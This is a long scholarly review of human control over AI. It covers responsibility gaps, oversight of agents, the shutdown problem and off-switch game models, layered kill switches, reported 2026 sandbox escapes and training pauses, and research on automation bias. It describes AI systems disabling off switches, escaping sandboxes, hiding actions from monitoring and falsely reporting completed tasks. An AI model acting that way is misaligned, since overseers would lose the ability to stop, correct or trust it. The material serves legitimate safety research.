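In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Veluwenkamp put safety first and deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that when a machine causes harm, either nobody did anything wrong and there is no blame to assign, or somebody did, perhaps a designer, manufacturer or regulator, and that person deserves indirect blame. They think the real problem is what they call a control gap, which exists when a machine falls short of the control it should have and so poses more risk than is morally acceptable.

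Two imaginary fleets of driverless cars show the difference between responsibility gaps and control gaps. One kills one person a year, in accidents that nobody could have foreseen. The other kills 20 people a year, and a manager who knew the risks accepts responsibility for every death. People who worry about responsibility gaps will be more troubled by the first fleet, and people who worry about control gaps by the second. Almost anyone would rather share the road with the first. The Uber crash also supports Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, because it involved a serious control gap that convicting the driver did nothing to close.

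But safety isn't all that people want from control. Kozlovski discusses a hiring manager named Herbert, who rejects an applicant named April on the advice of an accredited computer system. Herbert has good reason to trust the system, but it is biased against Black women, and he can't see how it reached its recommendation. Philosophers distinguish at least three ways in which he might be responsible:

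- He is *accountable* if he deserves blame. He probably doesn't, because he couldn't have known that he was discriminating.
- He is *answerable* if he can explain and justify the decision. All he can explain is why he trusted the computer.
- The decision is *attributable* to him if it expresses his own values, and it doesn't.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can say that the system was unacceptably risky and that its designers may be to blame. That seems true, but April is also owed an explanation from someone in a position to give one, and would be even if the system wronged very few people. Reducing risk and making someone answerable can also support each other, since people who expect to answer for a machine have a reason to look for its faults. The case of the second fleet's manager shows that this expectation doesn't always work.

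### AI agents that work through long tasks

The machines discussed so far make decisions that a person could, in principle, check one at a time. This is much harder with AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles correspondence for a professor who leads a research group. It answers routine messages, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, and it deals with dozens of items an hour. If it handles 40 items an hour and she takes a minute to check each, she spends 40 minutes of every hour checking and might as well write the replies herself.

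Checking each item might also miss the problem. The agent reasonably declines one meeting because the slot is taken and another because the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so by the end of the week most of the people it has turned away are students who needed supervision. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's terms, the agent has followed the professor's near reasons perfectly but ignored a distant one, which is that she cares a great deal about her students.

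Baum and colleagues think much of the professor's control has to come before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she writes what they call a normative agenda, which states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values and commitments it should take into account, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards, she reviews what the agent did, looking for patterns as well as single mistakes, and revises the agenda. She may discover commitments she had never thought to write down. She still intervenes while the agent works, but mainly when it meets one of the conditions for asking her.

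The agenda also allows a reply to Veluwenkamp's worry about impersonal reasons. The professor must protect her students because she is their supervisor, and must keep manuscripts confidential because her institution has rules about this. Even if these duties ultimately rest on reasons that everyone shares, they enter the agenda through her roles, so the agent is following her reasons. The reply works for people with well-defined roles but, as the paper acknowledges, it limits the account to cases where there is such a person.

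Suppose a professor sets a good agenda for an AI agent and inspects its work carefully, but the agent still exposes a confidential manuscript in a way nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that she has nothing to answer for, since she had no chance to respond to the reasons against what happened. Baum and colleagues reply that she did, because she could have taken precautions against that kind of harm. She therefore owes the manuscript's author an explanation, although she may not deserve blame. If the agent ignored a good agenda because of a design flaw, its provider must answer for the harm.

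This fills the responsibility gap by separating answering for an agent from being blamed for it. The distinction is fair, but the Uber case suggests that courts and newspapers may not respect it, and a person who must always answer for an agent could easily become its crumple zone, taking the blame for its failures. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the professor would need time and tools to do the job properly, and they warn that agendas and inspections could become a ritual that gives an illusion of control.

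Inspecting an agent's work afterwards is most useful when people can repair the damage. The professor can apologise to her students and see them next week, but she can't make a leaked manuscript confidential again. The account also doesn't yet cover groups of interacting agents, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Baum and colleagues say people shouldn't deploy a high-risk agent unless they can build it to follow an agenda and can inspect its work. They cite a test of working agents by Shapira and colleagues, in which some agents reported that they had completed a task when they hadn't. A professor who relied on her agent's report of its week could miss the failures she was looking for, so she would also need records the agent can't write or edit, such as the mail server's log.

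## Can an advanced system be given a reliable off switch?

A professor who catches her AI agent sending out a confidential manuscript will want to stop it first. She may be able to do this by closing the program. An off switch is any dependable means of stopping a system or its development, so it can be a button, a court order or a company's decision to halt training. Other kinds of control often depend on an off switch, because once people have stopped a machine, they have time to find out what went wrong.

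The idea of an off switch for thinking machines dates back at least to Turing (1951). In *A Transcript of Turing's Lecture*, he told BBC listeners that people might keep such machines in a subservient position "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He didn't discuss how well this would work, but he thought that even if it worked, people should feel humbled by machines cleverer than themselves.

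In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) doubted that anyone would reach the off switch in time, because a machine may act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before it finishes. He retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop.

On the morning of 1 August 2012, after a faulty update, software at the American trading firm Knight Capital began flooding the stock market with orders that no customer had placed. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and one attempted repair spread the fault to servers that had been working properly. The firm lost more than $460 million. Nothing in the software prevented a shutdown, and staff could have turned everything off at once if they had understood what was happening.

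### Why a machine might avoid being stopped

An off switch would be less reliable if the machine had a reason to keep people away from it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, with a more powerful machine. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent them, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. A more powerful machine might know about its switch and be able to disable it, copy itself to another server or talk people out of pressing the button. Whether it stops would then also depend on what the machine "wants", which is Thornley's shorthand for the goal it acts as if it had.

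Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 95% of the time. If it can disable the switch without hindering the delivery, it can succeed every time. A robot that simply maximises its chance of success will therefore disable the switch, as it would avoid any other obstacle. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot needs no survival instinct or fear of death to behave this way.

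Staying on helps with almost any goal, so it can seem that almost any capable machine will resist shutdown. Some theorists have tried to prove this by counting goals. Their argument is roughly that shutting down leads to only one future, while staying on leads to many. If there are ten possible futures, one of them shutdown, and each is equally likely to be the one that best serves the machine's goal, then staying on will serve that goal better in nine cases out of ten.

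But engineers don't pick a machine's goals at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that knowing what most rearrangements of a machine's values would favour is little help in predicting how the actual machine will behave. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a similar point with the example of someone who finds an unattended albino snake. She could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. Although she has never been in this situation, nobody would infer that she has only a one in four chance of walking away, because she has learned from other situations not to steal or be cruel. In tests, some of today's models have interfered with shutdown, but Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence about what future models would do when a catastrophe was at stake.

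Thorstad also points out that a request to stop can change what a machine prefers. His dog would rather eat the revolting thing it has found, but once told to drop it, the dog would rather drop it. A machine might likewise prefer to carry on until it is urgently asked to stop, and then prefer to stop, either because it cares about what people want or because it takes the request as a sign that something has gone badly wrong.

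This is a good reply to anyone who infers that a machine will resist shutdown merely because it has goals. It is less reassuring when training has given the machine the wrong goals, which is when people most need an off switch. Thorstad can say that the machine's values don't have to be very good, since a machine that often fails to do what people want might still stop when they warn it emphatically of a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training can reliably achieve even that, and neither side can settle the matter by reasoning about goals in general.

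### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned the thought that a request to stop is information into a mathematical model. A robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount *U* to a human. *U* is negative if the action would harm her. The robot is trying to benefit her, but it doesn't know what *U* is. It can do one of three things:

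- act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, which means proposing the action and leaving her free to press the switch.

If the human judges well, she allows the action when *U* is positive and presses the switch when *U* is negative. Deferring is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If the robot decides for itself, the best it can get is max(E[*U*], 0), and

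E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is never smaller because the human chooses the better option in each case, whereas the robot has to make one choice for all cases.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6, because the human will press the switch whenever the action would be harmful, so a robot whose goal is to benefit her has a good reason to leave the switch alone.

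The coffee robot had no such reason, because it was certain of its goal. It would treat someone pressing the switch as an accident that stops it from getting the coffee, while the robot in the game treats it as evidence that its plan was bad.

Real people make mistakes, however. Suppose the human gets it wrong at a rate *e*, so that she sometimes blocks good actions and sometimes allows bad ones. Deferring is now worth

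0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring to her is worth 5, still much better than acting, which is worth 2. If she errs 40% of the time, the two are worth the same, and if she errs more often than that, the robot does better to ignore her. The robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts is also 40%. When mistakes in either direction are equally bad, the robot defers to the human only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

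A machine sometimes ought not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch. But a sufficiently confident machine might treat an adult like the toddler.

### When the machine is sure of itself

If the robot in the example becomes more confident, it has less to gain from deferring:

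| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The calculation uses the robot's confidence, whether or not it is justified. A robot that is 99% sure of a disastrous plan has, by its own estimate, almost nothing to gain from letting anyone veto it. The incentive to accept human control is therefore weakest when a robot is confidently mistaken, which is when people would most want to stop it.

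The human may have to be even more reliable than the table suggests. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant called Rob who could book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to Alice is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90, so he is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking it outright is worth 40 on average, and deferring to an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. But if her answer misrepresents what she wants more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. The threshold is so low because booking a hotel that Alice dislikes leaves her only 5 worse off on average, whereas missing one that she would like leaves her 45 worse off.

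If Rob thinks Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, he will book the hotel whatever she says. People say yes when they mean no much more often than that, and sometimes they deceive themselves too. Rob would still have a reason to listen to Alice, since information can't hurt him if he is free to ignore it. But an off switch requires him to let her decide.

Neth thinks this undermines the purpose of the game. Its inventors wanted to make the machine uncertain because nobody knows how to write down everything that people want. But the machine will defer reliably only if it starts with suitable beliefs about what people want and how often they err, and those are probably just as hard to write down. He also doubts that every machine would try to learn what people prefer. One that gives extra weight to the worst outcome might avoid information because it could be misleading.

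Engineers might respond by making machines less certain of their own judgment. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) partly supports this, proving that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch when the human is imperfectly rational. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. For example, an assistant that checks before sending every email is easy to stop but not very helpful.

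*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Engineers therefore don't have to rely on the convenient patterns assumed in the original paper, but they still have to find out which pattern real people follow.

An off switch may be unreliable even when the human controlling it is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) models a robot and a human who know different things. Suppose a robot has seen test results showing that a risky-looking repair is safe, but can't pass them on. A sensible engineer who hasn't seen the results would stop the repair, so a robot designed to help her may go ahead without asking. More surprisingly, the paper also found that letting the two communicate a little can make the robot defer less.

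The off-switch game shows that a machine can have its own reason to accept correction, but that reason lasts only as long as the machine thinks the human's judgment is worth having. Deferring on those terms may be right for a colleague. But people want an off switch for the occasions when the machine thinks they are wrong, and this reason may not hold then.

### Machines that don't mind stopping

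Another approach is to make a machine indifferent to being shut down. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, examines a method called utility indifference. Suppose a machine expects to achieve 8 units of value if it keeps running. Its designers add a correction to its goals so that shutting down is also worth exactly 8. The machine then gains nothing by preventing a shutdown, even if it is certain that its plan is good.

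The correction has to make shutting down worth exactly as much to the machine as continuing to run. If shutting down is worth less, the machine will resist, and if it is worth more, the machine may provoke people into pressing the switch. Even then, the machine has no reason to look after the switch, and might cut its cable because the cable is in the way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result as a robot that is, at best, indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

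Thornley calls the general difficulty the shutdown problem. The task is to design a machine that

1. shuts down when someone presses the button;
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

A machine that sits idle until someone presses the button meets the first two requirements, but adding the third is difficult. Thornley proves three theorems about this, each under conditions that look harmless. A machine that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. A machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. A patient machine will also give up something now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. This is a problem because people want patient machines.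 A machine that cares only about the next minute won't act now to prevent a shutdown next week, but it also can't manage a long task such as a building project.

Thornley treats the theorems as a guide to what designers should change. One condition is that, given any two outcomes, the machine either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. People often do neither, as in Raz's choice between law and the clarinet, which a slightly higher salary doesn't settle. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training machines to have the same kind of gap in their preferences between outcomes in which they operate for different lengths of time. Such a machine would prefer a good day's work to a bad one, but it would have no preference between any day's work and any week's work, however much it achieved in the week.

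He argues that such a machine would behave roughly like a person who is certain that nothing she does affects when she will die. She might still save for retirement, in case she lives to see it, but she wouldn't spend anything on a seat belt. The machine would likewise plan for the different times it might stop, but wouldn't try to change when it stops.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested a way to train agents not to favour earlier or later shutdown. Their agents collect coins on a small grid. An agent might be able to reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays the shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. During training, an agent gets less reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length, and it can't remember its earlier choices, so it learns to choose between lengths at random. Once it has chosen a length, it should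 collect the best coins available in that time.

The training worked fairly well on grids the agents hadn't seen. Two types of agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 for how evenly they chose between run lengths, where 1 is best. Given the length of each run, they collected coins 11% and 18% more effectively than agents with ordinary training. A language model that chose between written descriptions of such situations scored 0.96 for evenness and a perfect 1 for effectiveness. But these are toy problems, and no agent could have outwitted the experimenters.

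Thorstad thinks the method makes agents give up too much value. In the example with two coins, an ideal agent presses the button half the time and collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent always presses it and collects 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the ideal agent would collect 51 on average and the ordinary agent 100. The ideal agent would still get the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of effectiveness, because the measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length.

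They chose this measure on purpose, because an agent that reliably picks the longer run prefers to keep going, and they want to remove that preference. They also expect the agent to lose less outside the grid, where no action guarantees a particular stopping time. There the agent would plan for every stopping time it thought possible instead of choosing at random. Still, it would give up some opportunities to do more good by running longer. That loss is a waste if resistance to shutdown is as unlikely as Thorstad suspects, but it seems small if resistance is likely and dangerous.

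One stranger proposal is to give a machine the goal of shutting itself down, but let it do so only after it has done some useful work. Such a machine would not resist being switched off, but it might threaten people to get shut down sooner than it would by working for them.

### Layers of a switch

People can also put the switch where the machine can't reach it. For a large AI system, this means several switches, which different people operate:

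| Layer | How people stop the system | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | The data centre's operator halts the program or the chips it runs on | Copies may be running somewhere else |
| Access to the model | The developer cancels the accounts and keys through which customers use it | Anyone who has downloaded the model can still run it |
| Power | Someone cuts off the electricity | Batteries and generators take over, and when they run out, everything else in the building stops too |
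| Network | The operator disconnects the system from the outside world | The system keeps running, and nobody can recall what it has already sent |

Several layers of protection help only if they don't fail together. If each of two layers fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. But if one administrator's password controls both layers, an agent that obtains it can defeat both, and the second layer adds very little.

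The people responsible for an off switch can fail too. Someone has to notice the problem, someone with authority has to decide to stop the system, and someone has to carry out the decision in time. Knight Capital's staff struggled with the first of these steps. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even with perfect hardware. A law requiring a machine to have a stop function doesn't ensure that anyone will be willing to use it.

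People's willingness to use an off switch depends largely on what else will stop. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Anyone deciding whether to shut down an AI system that runs a hospital's bookings has to expect similar disruption, possibly in response to a false alarm.

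Suppose a malfunction would cause $200 million of harm, and stopping the system would prevent it but cost $10 million. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a malfunction is above 5%. A few years later, more businesses depend on the system, and stopping it costs $100 million. Now the chance has to be above 50%. If the cost of stopping rises above $200 million, nobody acting on this calculation will use the off switch, even though it still works.

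Organisations can reduce the disruption caused by switching a system off. A hospital can practise running on paper for a day, a company can keep an older system ready to take over, and engineers can design a system so that one function can be stopped without stopping the rest. These preparations cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so they are tempting to skip. A government that wants reliable off switches should probably check the fallback arrangements as carefully as the switches themselves.

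### The training pauses of 2026

A system is much easier to stop before anyone depends on it. AI companies paused systems at this stage several times in 2026, and these pauses are among the few real cases of people stopping advanced AI on safety grounds.

OpenAI first paused its frontier training after the July attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company did so after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it was supposed to run, and that OpenAI also moved resources to safety. The company paused training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it announced this within hours of disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident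 that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future.

AWP's *Nach Hacks* gives a different trigger for the September pause, a test in which a model that should have had no internet access got answers from an outside chatbot. AWP also reports that the pause lasted eleven days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September, several days before the announcement. Outsiders could not easily have known that OpenAI had stopped, and it would be just as hard for them to tell if a company had secretly started again.

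OpenAI used the eleven days to repair the network layer of its switch. According to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, the company told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their isolated environment, then fixed the holes they found. One was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February without realising that it was dangerous, and hadn't yet released the corrected version. A company's off switch can therefore depend on software that its engineers didn't write and have little reason to inspect.

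OpenAI's most advanced models now train in what AWP calls an "offline world", a stored collection of web pages where they can practise searching without an internet connection. This is better than a rule against misusing the connection because it doesn't depend on the model obeying. But models that people use for research or shopping will eventually need the real internet, so the arrangement mostly protects against misuse during training.

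Anthropic postponed training its next model, whereas OpenAI interrupted work that was already under way. Postponing is easier because there is no half-finished model to protect. Both companies went on selling the models they had already released. The pauses show that a developer can halt training for days or weeks when its managers want to. They provide little evidence that anyone could withdraw a model that millions of people rely on, or stop a company whose managers didn't want to stop.

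No outside body had to approve the restart either. OpenAI chose the safeguards and judged when they were good enough, while competitors were catching up and, as Condon reports, President Trump was promising that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The Insider reports that two outside testing organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined some of the safeguards in a pilot review and found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has closed all the gaps, but until it did, the people in charge of the off switch might not have known there was a reason to use it.

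## Does a human overseer make decisions better?

Most automated decisions are too minor to justify shutting down the system that made them. If a bank's computer wrongly refuses someone a loan, a loan officer can reverse the refusal and leave the system running. Human oversight means that a person reviews an automated system's decisions in this way and may override them. Many people support it because they expect the person to catch the machine's mistakes. Researchers can test whether that happens, and part of the case for human control depends on what they find.

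Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 40% of the errors, which leaves 120. But she also overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 98 new errors. The total is now 218, slightly more than before her review. She would reduce the total only if she overturned fewer than 80 of the correct decisions, or about 0.8%.

In general, if a system errs at a rate *e*, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *f* of its correct decisions, she reduces the number of errors only if

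*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

The better the system, the harder this is. For a reviewer who always corrects 40% of the errors, the formula gives these limits:

| Errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors she corrects | Overturn rate at which she breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 800 | 10% |
| 200 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 8 | 0.08% |

The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which is often wrong. If she corrects 80 refusals that would have left families without money for food and adds 98 small overpayments, she may easily do more good than harm.

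### Why reviewers miss a machine's mistakes

A correction rate of 40% is plausible even for professionals, because people tend to accept an automated recommendation even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment shows that experts are susceptible to automation bias, but it doesn't measure how often they make mistakes in a clinic, where systems are wrong far less often and patients' health is at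 stake.

A reviewer can also miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

This may be partly the ordinary habit of trusting advice. When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert, the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Training doesn't reliably prevent this. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Users also defer more to an AI system when its output is harder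 to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

A system that rarely fails is especially hard to monitor. If a reviewer checks 100 decisions each working day and the system gets 2% wrong, she will see about two errors a day. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, she will see an error about once every five months, and may no longer know what one looks like. Each week without an error also gives her more evidence that the system is right, so it would be unfair to call her lazy if her attention slips. The safety driver in the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car had a similar job.

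The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation also deprives operators of practice. The machine handles the routine cases, and the operator has to take over in the unusual ones, which require the most skill. Doctors have begun to test this in colonoscopy, where AI can highlight growths on the screen. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. But the study compared two three-month periods and wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients might explain the drop.

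A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors found more while using AI but did not clearly keep the improvement afterwards. The trial followed a plan made in advance and adjusted for differences between patients, so it probably deserves more weight than the Polish study, though it can't rule out a modest loss. It is still unclear whether AI erodes doctors' skills.

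### People and AI together

Reviewers' mistakes would matter less if the knowledge people add still improved decisions overall. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The paper expresses the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly a number of standard deviations.

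On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Compared with the better of the two, combinations did worse at choosing between fixed options (−0.27) and better at tasks such as writing or making images (+0.19), although the gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, shows both patterns:

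| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, a human reviewer helps most where the machine is weak, and this benefit may shrink as machines improve.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers,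 and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. This could have introduced mistakes, but mistakes would be unlikely to reproduce the earlier finding by chance.

Medicine has examples of both results. In a trial with 50 physicians, which Sánchez also reviews, those who could consult GPT-4 about difficult cases did not clearly do better than those who couldn't (76% and 74%). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which it did help physicians modestly. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of two readings, and had 44% less reading to do. AI improved screening in that trial, but we don't know how much the radiologists added because the AI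 wasn't tested without them.

Sánchez hypothesizes that the difference arises because a radiologist can check a highlighted spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. This fits the finding that people defer more when checking is hard.

### Overseers with preferences of their own

People expect an overseer to notice discrimination as well as protect accuracy, but Kaya and Bogers (2026) complain that few studies compare how fair people, AI and the two together are in hiring. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real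 people who had already done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers knew how well each had performed.

Some of the professionals had no AI. Others had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which kind they had, and warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those users still followed its advice as much as the others followed the fair system's. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair system showed no gender preference, and those with the generic one favoured men. Neither system removed their bias about nationality.

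But participants often didn't follow the system's advice. Even when it rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following its advice every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on automated advice, rather than automation bias. The two can evidently coexist, because advice can lead people to discriminate even when they don't use the good information it contains. The stakes were a few euros, so professionals might take more care at work.

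*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites two studies comparing judges with algorithms. Angelova and colleagues found that when judges overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations, about 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the rest did better. However, in the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court, Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than the judges made, and that showing judges its scores didn't clearly help them. Together, the studies don't justify assuming that the algorithm decides better than judges, or that any given judge will know when to override it.

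### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do more harm than not requiring it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 such policies and finds that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He also finds that, because people assume the oversight works, the policies make it acceptable for governments to use algorithms that would otherwise look too unreliable or controversial.

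One of his examples is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sent to prison after seeing a score for his risk of reoffending. The company that sold the software kept its formula secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using such scores if they received written warnings about the scores' limits and didn't let a score determine the sentence. The court relied on judges to make up for the software's weaknesses. If they can't, relying on them has helped bring a doubtful tool into the courtroom and done little to protect the defendant, and the judge may also be blamed for the software's mistakes.

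Green doesn't want algorithms to run unsupervised, and his argument doesn't show that they would do better that way. He wants agencies to be accountable before anyone uses a system. They would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, present evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. This could stop a bad system before it affected anyone, whereas a human reviewer sees its decisions one case at a time. The process is also slower, and some agencies would no doubt write a long report without changing what they do.

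Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reply that oversight sometimes works, since child-welfare staff have corrected an algorithm's bad advice. But in their experiment, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The researchers want regulators to require tests of human oversight, which is close to what Green asks for.

### Giving the reviewer a better job

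If oversight fails because the job is badly designed, it might work with a better design. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several conditions. The loan officer has to know that she may override the computer, and her career mustn't suffer because doing so slows her down. She needs to see the system's confidence and its limits while she is deciding. Her training should include cases that her trainers know the system got wrong. Similarly, airport scanners sometimes show staff an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag, which keeps them alert and lets managers measure how many they miss.

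*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that it also matters which decisions reach the reviewer. Suppose the system flags the 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions in which it has the lowest confidence, and these contain 150 of its 200 errors. The same reviewer now checks only those. She corrects 60 errors and wrongly overturns about 9 of the 850 correct decisions, so total errors fall from 200 to about 149, and she checks only a tenth of the decisions. However, nobody reviews the other 50 errors, which the system made with higher confidence. The method also fails if the system's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

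Assigning people and AI different parts of a task may help more than assigning them different cases. *AutoAnalysis* found that human-AI combinations did better when they divided tasks this way, although other features of those experiments may explain the difference. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check whether a court may rule against a defendant who never answered the lawsuit. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they needed for each requirement by over 25%.

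Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built an interface that shows what a task requires and what an AI agent has assumed. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were no more accurate. A manager who relied on their confidence could wrongly conclude that their decisions had improved. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, so a design that works in a laboratory may not work in an office.

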